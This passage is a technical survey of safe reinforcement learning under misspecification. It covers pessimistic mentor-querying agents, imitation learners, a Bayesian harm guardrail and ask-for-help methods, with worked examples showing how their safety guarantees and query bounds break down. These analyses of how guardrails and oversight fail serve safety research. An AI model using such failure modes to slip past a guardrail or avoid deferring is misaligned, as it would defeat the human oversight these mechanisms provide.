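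*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives finite-sample guarantees for an agent that maximizes long-run average reward. It assumes weak communication, which roughly rules out choices that permanently trap the agent in a worse part of the environment. This assumption excludes many of the irreparable errors that are a reason for caution.

Cohen and Hutter object that robust planning of this kind assumes the agent approximately knows the transition probabilities for every state and action. To learn these, the agent would have to explore every state, including the failure states that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

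The objection is strong if the set has the same small radius everywhere. Grand-Clément mentions adjusting the radius to the number of observations instead. The radius for an untried action then has to be 1, since there are no data on its outcome. The agent can plan without having seen any failures, and it will avoid an untried action if some possible outcome is bad enough. But the larger radius weakens the comparison with the best policy. If the best policy relies on an untried action, its worst-case value may be close to zero, and the robust agent may choose a much worse policy.

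The radius also can't depend only on the amount of data, because more data doesn't remove misspecification. It must stay at least η however much data there is, or the set may exclude the true environment.

### Accuracy where the agent actually goes

Requiring a small error for every state and action is often unrealistic. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* notes that several positive results depend on this requirement, while other studies use different notions of misspecification. An obvious alternative is to require only a small average error over the data.

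Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that collects transitions from a fixed exploration distribution, fits the best model in its class, and computes the best policy for that model. Let η̄ be the fitted model's average error in variation distance under the exploration distribution. For each policy, let c be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and action and how often the exploration distribution does. With costs between 0 and 1 and exact planning, the learned policy's total discounted cost exceeds that of any comparison policy by at most

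(c_learned + c_comparison) · γη̄/(1 − γ)².

If both ratios are 1, the bound is the earlier planning bound with the average error in place of the largest error. But the ratios can be huge. Suppose exploration covers 10,000 combinations of state and action equally, and the learned policy spends half its time on one of them, which gives a ratio of 5,000. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then about 50 out of 100 even if η̄ is only one in a million. The danger is real, because an average error that small is compatible with an error of 1% on that single combination. Ross and Bagnell show that their bound holds with equality in some examples.

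The ratio for the comparison policy is less of a problem, since the designer can collect data from an expert or near a desired trajectory. The learned policy is harder to anticipate because it depends on the model's mistakes. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a helicopter whose model is accurate near the trajectory an expert flew. The policy computed from the model takes the helicopter into other regions, where the model is inaccurate and control is poor.

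Their remedy is to keep collecting data while the policy changes. In each round, the agent runs a good policy for its current model, adds samples from the exploration distribution, and updates the model on the new data. The updates follow an online learning algorithm with low regret, so the average prediction error over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in the class. If a model makes errors in states its own policy visits, those errors now appear in the training data. The guarantee therefore no longer depends on how far the learned policy differs from the exploration distribution, and only the comparison policy has to stay close to it. Ross and Bagnell report that the method worked well on a simulated helicopter learning aerobatic manoeuvres.

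The guarantee still requires some model in the class to have low error on the data collected in this way. Nobody can check this until the agent has visited the states its policies lead to, and it may crash in reaching them. That risk is acceptable in a simulator, but not with a real helicopter when nobody can intervene.

Measuring the error is also difficult. Each visit reveals one next state, not the whole distribution, so the agent can't compute the variation distance directly. It can fit the model by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the average KL divergence, but this guarantees only that the average variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The loss bound therefore grows with the square root of the KL error. Even with both ratios equal to 1 and γ = 0.99, a KL error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 140, which is more than the agent could lose.

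### A simulator that is wrong in only a few places

A model can also be almost perfect for most state-action pairs and completely wrong for a few. The useful measure is then the number of wrong pairs, as with yes-or-no labels. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, shows that even one wrong pair can make a simulator worthless.

Jiang's example is a grid in which a wall separates the agent from a reward. The wall has one gate, and an attempt ends if the agent hits a solid part. The simulator's only mistake is that the gate is closed, but this means the agent learns nothing from the simulator about where to look and may have to test every part of the wall. The number of attempts grows with the size of the grid, even though the simulator still has only one mistake.

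Jiang requires the simulator to be "always optimistic", which means that replacing any subset of its wrong predictions with the truth must never lower its best achievable value below that of the real environment. Requiring only that the simulator offer some way to reach the reward doesn't help much. A simulator with an open gate in the wrong place meets this weaker requirement with only two mistakes, but once the agent has tried the false gate and corrected the simulator, the agent is left with the useless version that has no gate.

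Under this condition, an agent can learn at a cost that depends on the number n of wrong combinations and not on the total number of states or actions. It runs the simulator's best policy in the real environment. If the policy does about as well as the simulator predicts, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it collects more transitions with the same policy until it has enough data on some combination, replaces the simulator's prediction with the observed frequencies, and computes a new policy. For episodes of L steps with total reward between 0 and 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best after about

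n(n + ln(1/δ))L⁴/ε³

episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithms, where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

When the condition fails, the agent still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. It competes with the lowest optimal value among all the partly corrected simulators rather than with the best real policy. In one variation of the grid, a smaller reward lies behind another opening that the simulator represents correctly. The agent may miss the main reward, which is behind the gate that the simulator wrongly represents as closed, but it is still guaranteed about as much as the smaller reward.

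Many simulators are too complicated to edit, so Jiang's second algorithm instead ends a simulated episode whenever it reaches a state-action combination where the data have shown the simulator to be wrong. This amounts to assuming that no further reward follows. It reduces L⁴ to L² in the bound but can discard useful routes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that passing through the gate takes the agent straight to the reward, the algorithm treats the gate as closed, and the guarantee becomes vacuous even though the gate is open.

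With 10 wrong combinations, 10 steps per episode, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the two formulas give roughly 1.5 billion and 15 million episodes. Numbers this large are useful only for very large environments. The rest of the simulator must also be very accurate, because a combination counts as wrong if its error exceeds ε/(10L²) = 0.0001 for the first algorithm or ε/(5L) = 0.002 for the second.

The agent also has to consult the simulator while it collects data. Jiang proves that no algorithm can achieve a bound polynomial in n, L and 1/ε if the agent chooses all its experiments without looking at the simulator, even when the simulator is always optimistic. If such a bound were possible, the agent could reuse one small set of data with many simulators, each with a different pair of actions marked as the most rewarding. By comparing the actions pair by pair, it could find the best one among a huge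 number with far less data than is known to be necessary.

Both algorithms find the simulator's mistakes by acting where it is wrong and observing what happens. In the numerical example, the second algorithm's formula requires the agent to observe a combination about 146,000 times before deciding whether the simulator is wrong about it. The agent can make that many observations only if every episode starts afresh, unaffected by earlier failures.

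## The Bayesian pessimistic agent when the true environment is outside its class

Robust planning needs to be given a set of possible environments. The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter builds such a set itself at every step, using its observations, and asks a mentor for help instead of exploring. If the true environment μ is not in the agent's class, a version of the safety guarantee still holds, but the guarantees about reward and queries can fail even when the class contains a fairly accurate environment.

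### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a finite or countably infinite class of environments. An environment's behaviour can depend on the whole history, so the agent can allow for worlds in which no situation ever recurs. The agent also has a class of policies that the mentor might be following. Every member of each class has a positive prior weight, and the weights in each class sum to 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent scales values to the same range.

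1. The agent updates its posterior weights. The weight w(ν|h) of environment ν after history h is proportional to w(ν)ν(h), where w(ν) is the prior weight and ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions. The agent updates the mentor policies in the same way, using only the steps on which the mentor acted.
2. It makes a shortlist of the most probable environments, adding them in order until their weights total more than β, a number a little below 1.
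3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over the shortlist.
4. It draws one environment and one mentor policy at random from the posteriors and calculates the value of that policy in that environment. If this exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the agent defers to the mentor. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

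Suppose four environments have weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and β = 0.95. The shortlist contains the first three, and the agent ignores the fourth. If an action leads to ruin in the third environment, the agent avoids it even if it is excellent in the first two.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any shortfall in the value of the agent's policy relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero. The probability of a query also goes to zero. Neither result includes a rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in environments this general, because some contain traps.

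Both proofs rely on the truth having positive weight. Every environment then either loses all its weight in the long run or comes to agree with μ about what will happen under the agent's behaviour, so the shortlist ends up predicting the agent's rewards correctly. The true environment and the mentor's true policy also keep some weight, so if the mentor were doing better than the agent, the agent would keep drawing that pair, keep asking the mentor, and learn what the mentor does. If μ is not in the class, the environments that keep their weight need not agree with μ or with each other. If the mentor's policy is missing, the agent may never draw a policy that shows how well the mentor is doing.

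### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event E is a set of combinations of a history and a next action, such as a robot pharmacist dispensing two particular drugs together. According to the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor does so or E never happens. The designers don't need to know what E is, but the class must contain a copy of μ that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. If the copy's prior weight is c times that of μ, the chance that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

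(1 − β)/(c·w(μ)).

For example, with w(μ) = 0.01, c = 0.1 and β = 0.999999, the bound is 0.001.

Until E happens, μ and its copy fit the history equally well, so the copy's posterior weight stays at c times that of μ. The shortlist leaves out less than 1 − β of the total weight, so it includes the copy whenever the copy's weight is at least 1 − β. In the copy, an action that causes E leads to no reward, so any policy that takes that action has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers.

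The only danger is that μ, and its copy with it, will lose too much weight. When observations come from μ, 1/w(μ|h) is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. A nonnegative martingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. This martingale starts at 1/w(μ), and the agent is safe as long as 1/w(μ|h) stays below c/(1 − β), which is c·w(μ)/(1 − β) times the starting value. The chance of ever reaching that threshold is therefore at most (1 − β)/(c·w(μ)).

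This proof uses μ's membership in the class to give μ a positive prior weight and to make 1/w(μ|h) a martingale. It also needs the copy of μ to be in the class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using the class of all environments that a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits, which contains the copy if a program can also detect E within similar limits.

### When the best environment is slightly wrong

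Suppose that μ is missing, but that the class contains an environment ν and its zero-reward copy, and that no history is more than C times as probable under μ as under ν:

μ(h) ≤ C·ν(h) for every history h.

The bound for this case adapts the proof above and is not a theorem in the paper. If ν were the truth, the chance of failure would be at most (1 − β)/(c·w(ν)), where c is now the copy's weight relative to ν. The agent's behaviour depends only on the history, so anything that can happen is at most C times as likely in μ as in ν. The chance of failure in μ is therefore at most

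C(1 − β)/(c·w(ν)).

C can remain finite for ever only if ν is almost right, so the bound degrades less gracefully than it appears to. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2010) explains that a bound of this kind implies that ν's predictions about the entire future converge to the true probabilities. A small error that persists at every step rules out this convergence. For example, no finite C works for ever if ν gives a fair coin a 49.95% chance of heads.

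If the true probability of the next observation can be up to e^κ times its probability under ν, C can grow to e^(κT) after T steps. For this coin, κ = 0.001, so a bound that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.01 after about 2,300 steps and 0.1 after about 4,600. By about step 6,900 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A designer can compensate by raising β, but keeping the bound at 0.001 for 10,000 steps would require making 1 − β about 22,000 times smaller.

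These figures assume the worst possible history, in which the coin always lands heads. Setting aside a small probability of unusual histories gives a better bound. After a million tosses of a fair coin, there is a 99% chance that the actual history is at most 17 times as probable under μ as under ν. The chance of failure is then at most 0.01 + 17 × 0.001, or 0.027. Log C typically grows at a rate proportional to the square of the coin's error, so halving the error makes the guarantee last about four times as long. Underestimating rare outcomes weakens the guarantee more. If ν makes a breakdown half as likely as it is, each breakdown doubles C, and if ν rules breakdowns out, the first one permanently reduces ν's weight to zero.

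The decline weakens the proof, and it can also lead the agent to cause E. Suppose the class also contains a rival environment that has no zero-reward copy but predicts ordinary observations slightly better than ν, so that its weight relative to ν grows by a factor of e^0.001 per step. Let ν start with a weight of 0.01, its copy with 0.001, and the rival with almost everything else. After about 6,900 steps of ordinary observations that have nothing to do with E, the copy's weight falls below 10⁻⁶. An agent with β = 0.999999 then drops the copy from the shortlist, although it is the only environment in which E leads to zero reward. If the remaining environments predict high reward from E, the agent will cause it.

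### A copy for every environment

The designer can prevent this by giving the rival a zero-reward copy too. Suppose every environment in the original class has one, with c times its own prior weight. Until E happens, each copy fits the history exactly as well as its original. However the weights move between environments, the copies together always hold a share of c/(1 + c). The shortlist leaves out less than 1 − β, so if

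1 − β ≤ c/(1 + c),

it always contains at least one copy. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

This extension of the proof doesn't use μ. Whatever the true environment is, the agent never causes E for the first time, as long as some environment in the class gives the observed history a positive probability. With c = 0.1, even β = 0.91 is enough. The original proof needs the true environment to be in the class because it follows the copy of a single environment, which can lose its weight. The extension uses the total weight of all the copies, which can't fall in this way.

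A prior that favours short programs, with weights proportional to 2^(−length), automatically includes suitable copies. The program for a copy is the original program plus a part that detects E. If that part takes 20 bits, c is about one in a million for every environment, and β = 0.9999999 is enough.

The guarantee covers only events that a program can recognize from the history and the next action. A program can easily check whether the robot is about to dispense two named drugs together, but to detect lethal combinations in general it would have to encode which combinations are lethal. If no environment in the class models the pharmacology correctly, there may be no such detector, and realizability matters again. The agent also avoids harmless and even useful new events that are equally easy to describe, until the mentor causes them.

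### Certainty about a wrong coin

No similar change makes the results on reward and queries hold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a class with two models of a coin, which give heads a probability of p and 1 − p. The real coin is fair. If p is 0.6 and the models have equal prior weights, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads outnumber tails by 8, the odds are about 26 to 1, so the 0.6 model has 96% of the weight.

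The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails is a random walk, which reaches every integer infinitely often, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other. More data makes the swings larger. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 94% chance that one model has at least 96% of the posterior weight, although the two are equally wrong.

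A betting game shows the effect on the pessimistic agent. Each round it can bet on heads, bet on tails or pass. A winning bet pays 0.9, a losing bet pays 0.1, and passing pays 0.55. In the true environment, either bet pays 0.5 on average, so passing is best. With β = 0.95, the agent passes as long as both models are on its shortlist, because either bet would pay only 0.42 on average under one of them. Once it has seen 8 more heads than tails, only the 0.6 model is left on the shortlist, and under that model betting on heads pays 0.58 on average. The agent then bets on heads and earns 0.05 less per round on average than a mentor who always passes.

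The agent doesn't ask the mentor either, since passing is worth 0.55 under both models and it expects 0.58 from betting. Each time it bets, it is confident and wrong. As the run gets longer, the agent spends almost all its time in this state, so its value doesn't approach the mentor's. Raising β to 0.999999 only postpones the first bet, from about 64 tosses on average to about 1,225. The loss is moderate, no worse than that of an ordinary planner that trusts one of the two models, but the agent has lost the extra protection pessimism was supposed to provide.

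The query probability can also fail to converge. Suppose instead that the mentor always bets on heads, the agent knows this, and the agent considers only the next reward. Whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal, both models are on the shortlist and the worst-case value is 0.55. The agent draws the 0.6 model with probability one half, and in that model the mentor's policy is worth 0.58. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, as in the paper's example, the agent then asks with probability 0.015. The overall query probability therefore returns to 0.0075 every time the counts are equal, which happens infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

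The coin example depends on an exact tie, but a posterior can also go wrong without one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) took data whose noise varied between inputs and fitted regression models that assume constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior concentrated on worse and worse models with more and more parameters. A shortlist of the most probable environments could likewise exclude the better ones.

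Weaker standards of prediction don't necessarily remove the problem. Ryabko measures a predictor's error by its average one-step KL divergence from the truth. There is a single predictor whose error goes to zero on every stationary process, meaning one whose statistics don't change over time. But if the truth can be any process, no predictor can always do as well in the long run as the best stationary predictor. Some predictor can always match the best one with finite memory, so the effect of dropping realizability depends on the class.

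### When the agent's actions choose its data

In most environments, unlike in the coin example, the agent's actions affect what it observes and therefore which wrong model ends up with the most posterior weight. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses this for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a model at random from its posterior and takes the best action under that model. The pessimistic agent also draws a model from its posterior when deciding whether to defer.

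Suppose a firm can charge a high price, which earns 5 per period on average, or a low price, which earns 4, with some noise in both cases. Model A predicts 5 for the high price and 3 for the low one, so the high price is optimal under A. Model B predicts 2 and 4, so the low price is optimal under B. Each model is exactly right about the price that is optimal under it and wrong about the other. Charging the high price therefore produces evidence for A, and charging the low price produces evidence for B. The firm will settle on one model by chance. If it settles on B, it will forever earn an average of 1 less per period than it would by charging the high price.

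Now suppose model A predicts 8 and 4, and model B predicts 4 and 7. When the firm charges the high price, as A recommends, A is off by 3 and B by only 1. When it charges the low price, as B recommends, B is off by 3 and A is exactly right. Following either model produces data that favor the other, so the firm keeps switching between the two prices and charges the wrong one in a fixed share of periods. Dai and colleagues prove that regret grows in proportion to time in this case, and also in the first case if the firm settles on the wrong model. They credit Nyarko (1991) with the first example of such endless cycling, a monopolist with a mistaken model of demand.

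These theorems don't apply directly to the pessimistic agent, because it chooses its actions differently, but it can also get stuck in the first case. Suppose we rescale profits to lie between 0 and 1, and only B is left on the agent's shortlist. The agent charges the low price, B's lead grows every period, and the agent draws A less and less often. Under B, a mentor who charges the high price earns only 2, so the agent has no reason to ask. It may never ask again, even though the mentor would earn more.

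### Imitating the mentor instead

An agent that only imitates its mentor doesn't need a model of the environment. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) keeps a posterior over policies that the mentor might be following. It shortlists each policy whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all policies at least as probable, including that policy. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted policy gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, if the choice is between heads and tails, and two shortlisted policies choose heads with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator chooses heads and tails with probability 0.4 each and queries with probability 0.2.

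The theorems assume that the mentor's policy is in the class. If w is its prior weight, it stays on the shortlist for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The query probabilities θ₁, θ₂, … at successive steps satisfy

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where E denotes the expected value and |A| is the number of actions. Since α must be smaller than w, the right-hand side grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, which would allow the imitator to query with probability 0.1 for more than 10¹⁸ steps.

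The imitator needed far fewer queries in an experiment. It had to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, using a class of 531,441 policies that included the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made about 487 queries on average, and no client left because of unsuitable recommendations.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability that the imitator causes an event that would have been unlikely under the mentor. The bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the mentor does, but extremely slowly. With the numbers above, even for a single step, the bound is below 1 only when that probability is below about e^(−169,000).

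The paper leaves approximate realizability open, but the argument for the pessimistic agent carries over. Suppose the class contains a policy π such that the mentor never chooses an action with more than e^κ times the probability that π gives it. The imitator updates its posterior only when it asks, so the factor C grows with the number of queries Q and not with the number of steps. The chance that π has ever left the shortlist is then at most

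e^(κQ)·α/w(π).

With κ = 0.001 and 487 queries, e^(κQ) is only 1.6. If the exponent counted all 32,768 steps instead of just the queries, the factor would be about 10¹⁴. As long as π stays on the shortlist, the imitator acting on its own never gives an action a higher probability than π does. This is useful if π also avoids whatever the mentor avoids.

This doesn't guarantee that the imitator becomes accurate. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the two candidate policies give the first action probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.0001, one policy leaves the shortlist once the mentor has chosen one action 23 more times than the other, which takes 529 queries on average. The remaining policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator never queries again and its posterior stops changing, whereas the pessimistic agent's posterior would keep swinging.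 The imitator's error then stays at 0.1 per step, the same as that of the best policy in its class.

A constant error per step still adds up. Over 100 steps, the imitator with the 0.6 policy takes the first action about 60 times and the mentor about 50 times, and the variation distance between their behaviour is about 0.68. For models trained to predict the next item in a sequence, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) likewise reports that the standard guarantee doesn't depend on the sequence's length when the class contains the truth, but that under misspecification it gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

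### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use cautious Bayesian reasoning to check another system's actions. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Averaging over all theories could hide the prediction of a correct theory that has little weight, so the guardrail searches for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm.

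If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can pick the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, that theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm. The proof requires the true theory to eventually have the largest posterior weight. If the true theory is missing, the paper suggests substituting the theories closest to it in KL divergence, whose total weight goes to 1. But the guardrail's estimate is then only guaranteed to be at least the probability of harm that such a theory predicts, which may be lower than the true probability.

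Suppose heads is harmful in the coin example, so the real risk is 50%. After 8 more tails than heads, the 0.4 model has 96% of the weight. Its weight times its harm probability is 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.38, compared with 0.02 for the 0.6 model, so the guardrail uses the 0.4 model and estimates the risk at 40%. If it blocks actions with a risk above 45%, it will allow this one. The estimate is too low even though both models are equally close to the truth and together hold all the weight.

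When observations aren't independent, the guardrail uses the same kind of shortlist as the imitator and takes the highest estimate on it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least the real risk at every step. For the coin, α = 0.01 keeps the 0.6 model on the shortlist until tails outnumber heads by 12, and the guardrail then makes the same mistake.

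Suppose the class contains only an approximation ν of the true environment. When harm is a possible outcome of the next step, the real risk is at most e^κ times the risk under ν. By the earlier argument, the shortlist keeps ν with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ·w(ν)/C. Misspecification therefore hardly changes the risk estimate, but over a long run it can require a much longer shortlist. With w(ν) = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001, α must be below 0.0005 at the start and below 0.0000005 after 6,900 steps.

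A longer shortlist makes the guardrail more restrictive. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that chose among ten actions, with rewards set by one of 1,024 possible rules. An episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with both less reward and more explosions. The true rule was always among the candidates, so the experiment doesn't test misspecification. The paper's open problems include errors in the learned approximation and theories that describe only part of the world.

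### A class that contains every computable environment

One response to these problems is to use Cohen and Hutter's class of all semicomputable environments, which is so large that it should contain the true environment. For the imitator, Cohen and colleagues suggest the class of all computable policies.

The computation is infeasible because it would have to test about 10³⁰¹ strings as candidate programs at a length of 1,000 bits alone. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator becomes computable if its class contains only programs that run in linear time, but they consider this only marginally more practical. This restriction also excludes any mentor whose behaviour takes longer to compute.

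The true environment μ also has a tiny prior weight in such a class. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For the original safety bound to be 0.001 with c = 0.1, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻³⁰⁵. For the imitator, the factor 1/w⁴ becomes about 10¹²⁰⁴. These numbers depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Giving every environment a zero-reward copy avoids the problem of μ's tiny weight for the original safety bound, because β then depends on the length of the program that detects E rather than the length of the program for μ.

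Both papers propose reducing the problem by letting the mentor act for the first N steps and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. To raise a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to about one half, the observations must supply roughly 1,000 bits of evidence against rival hypotheses. If each step supplies a tenth of a bit, that takes about 10,000 steps. But rivals that make the same predictions as the truth during those steps lose no weight relative to it. In an extreme case that Cohen and colleagues describe, one rival disagrees with the truth at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so each step eliminates only one of them.

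In a smaller class that excludes the true environment, the same training period can do harm. It shifts posterior weight toward whichever environment best predicts what the mentor ordinarily observes, even if a slightly less accurate one correctly models a danger that the mentor has always avoided.

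## Mentor-query bounds when the mentor is outside the policy class

A Bayesian agent decides whether to ask for help by comparing its hypotheses, so a poor set of hypotheses can also stop it from asking. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues instead base the decision on how far the current state is from states in which the mentor has already shown what to do. This distance doesn't depend on the policy class, so a mentor outside the class can't make any single mistake much worse. But the proof also requires mistakes to be rare, and a small amount of misspecification is enough to invalidate the argument that they are.

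### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

Suppose a car has two actions, braking and driving on. Its state has n = 2 dimensions, speed and the gap to the car ahead, scaled so that no two states are more than 1 apart. The agent has eight candidate rules for when to brake, and realizability means that one of them is the mentor's. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm chooses among the rules and proposes an action. The agent also keeps a list of the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help and what the mentor did in each. It treats each proposal as follows.

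1. It looks for the nearest state on its list in which the mentor took the proposed action.
2. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, or if there is no such state, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the current state to the list.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. With a small fixed probability, whether or not the state was familiar, it also asks the mentor for a label and passes this to the learning algorithm.

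The agent never observes how risky an action was. It relies instead on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action in state s′ is used in state s, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own action in s would give by at most

L · (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. The mentor may swerve left in one state and right in the next, as long as both are about equally safe in each. The assumption excludes cases where copying the mentor's action from a nearly identical state would be deadly.

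If the agent takes a wrong action proposed by the learning algorithm, the mentor must have taken that action in some state within ε of the current one. The mistake therefore adds at most Lε to the risk.

### Three reductions

The policy class keeps mistakes rare, which is necessary even when the loss from each one is small. An agent with no policy class could copy the mentor's action from the nearest state on its list, but it might then lose Lε at every step, or LεT in total. To make that total small, ε would have to be below 1/T, and covering a two-dimensional space that finely could take on the order of T² queries.

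Plaut and colleagues prove their result with three reductions, each of which uses a guarantee for an easier problem to derive one for a harder problem.

When the agent asks for labels on k random steps out of T, instead of on every step, the mistake bound grows by a factor of T/k. If the learning algorithm would make at most R mistakes on k labelled steps, the agent's proposals are wrong at most (T/k)·R times on average over all T steps. If the mentor's policy is in the class, R can be as low as the class's Littlestone dimension d, which is at most 3 for eight rules.

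The distance test keeps the risk of catastrophe low when mistakes are rare. The agent's excess risk is the amount by which its chance of a catastrophe exceeds the mentor's in the same states. With M wrong proposals, the excess risk is at most LεM. The agent makes k random queries and at most M queries on wrong proposals. Otherwise, it queries the mentor only in states more than ε from every listed state with the same mentor action. In n dimensions, there can be only about 1/εⁿ such states per action.

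The remaining step derives high reward from low risk in environments where actions can have permanent effects. Because the agent never observes the risks, its guarantee holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalization. We can therefore define the catastrophe as the next state falling outside a set X, for any X. If the excess risk is at most r for every X, the agent's and mentor's state distributions differ by at most r at every step. This difference lowers reward by at most r per step, so over T steps the agent loses at most rT, plus one unit for each wrong action. This requires local generalization for the transition probabilities, but not for the rewards.

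Plaut and colleagues choose

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

Regret and the number of queries are then both sublinear in T, of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) up to logarithms and factors that depend on L, the class and the size of the state space. The same rates hold for classes of finite VC dimension if the states aren't too concentrated in any small region.

For the car, let T = 1,000,000 and L = 1. Then k = 100,000 and ε = 0.01, so the agent makes at most 30 wrong proposals and its excess risk is at most 0.3. Under the proof's bounds, it makes at most about 160,000 queries and loses at most about 300,000 units of reward out of a million. With ten dimensions instead of two, k alone would be about 534,000, more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the rates as "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

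### Why ordinary agnostic regret is too high

The mentor's policy has to be in the class because the number of wrong proposals depends on this assumption. Without realizability, the usual regret over k labelled steps is of order √k, and Plaut and colleagues say that rates of this kind are too weak to give sublinear regret in the final bound.

Scaling √k up by T/k gives about T/√k wrong proposals, even if the best policy in the class makes none. The excess risk is then of order LεT/√k, which is at least Lε√T because k can't exceed T. It therefore goes to zero only if ε shrinks faster than 1/√T. But covering the state space at that distance can take more than T^(n/2) queries, which is at least T when n ≥ 2. For the car, ε would have to be well below 0.001, and in a run of one million steps the limit on queries from unfamiliar states would exceed 3 million per action.

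The ordinary rate works in one dimension. With k = T^(2/3) and ε slightly below T^(−2/3), the excess risk goes to zero with only slightly more than T^(2/3) queries.

The √k term can be avoided, though. Plaut and colleagues use another bound, from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in their proof for classes of finite VC dimension. It limits a learner's expected mistakes to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the sum of the best policy's mistakes and ln N, where N is the number of policies. The bound holds whether or not the mentor is in the class, and each mistake the best policy makes adds about 1.58 to it.

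### A mentor who sometimes departs from every policy

Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on a fraction η of the T steps. The following calculation is worked out here from the proofs of Plaut and colleagues, who don't treat this case. The random labels are a fair sample of all steps, so the best policy makes about ηk mistakes on them. Scaling up by T/k gives

wrong proposals ≤ 1.58(ηT + (T/k)·ln N).

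The distance test needs no change. A listed action is one the mentor really took, whether or not any policy in the class would have taken it, so each undetected mistake still costs at most Lε. Hence

excess risk ≤ 1.58·Lε(ηT + (T/k)·ln N).

The limit on queries also rises by at most 1.58ηT, because the agent may ask whenever a proposal is wrong.

Suppose the mentor also brakes in a small patch of states where all eight rules drive on. Well inside the patch, the mentor has not driven on in any state within ε, so the agent asks. It asks again on every later visit, because the test checks only for nearby states where the mentor took the proposed action. Undetected mistakes occur only near the edge of the patch, where braking and driving on are almost equally safe. The class's errors therefore mainly cause extra queries when they are far from the mentor's boundaries between actions, and small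 extra risks when they are close.

The extra queries are proportional to η and easy to live with. If η is 1%, the agent may have to ask about an extra 1.6% of steps for ever. The extra risk is a much bigger problem. With the paper's choice of ε, its limit is of order

L·η·T^(n/(n+1)),

so it vanishes only if η shrinks faster than T^(−n/(n+1)). For the car, the limit on excess risk is about 0.33 when η = 0 and roughly doubles with only 20 disagreements in a million steps. At η = 1% the formula gives about 159, which guarantees nothing. The reward guarantee fails as well, since it multiplies the excess risk by T.

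A designer who knows roughly how many disagreements to expect, say K, can choose a smaller ε. Keeping the risk small requires ε well below 1/K, and the covering queries then number more than Kⁿ. These stay sublinear if K grows more slowly than T^(1/n), whereas the paper's ε requires K to grow more slowly than T^(1/(n+1)). In two dimensions over a million steps, ignoring constants, the tolerable number of disagreements rises from about 100 to about 1,000, which is still only one step in a thousand.

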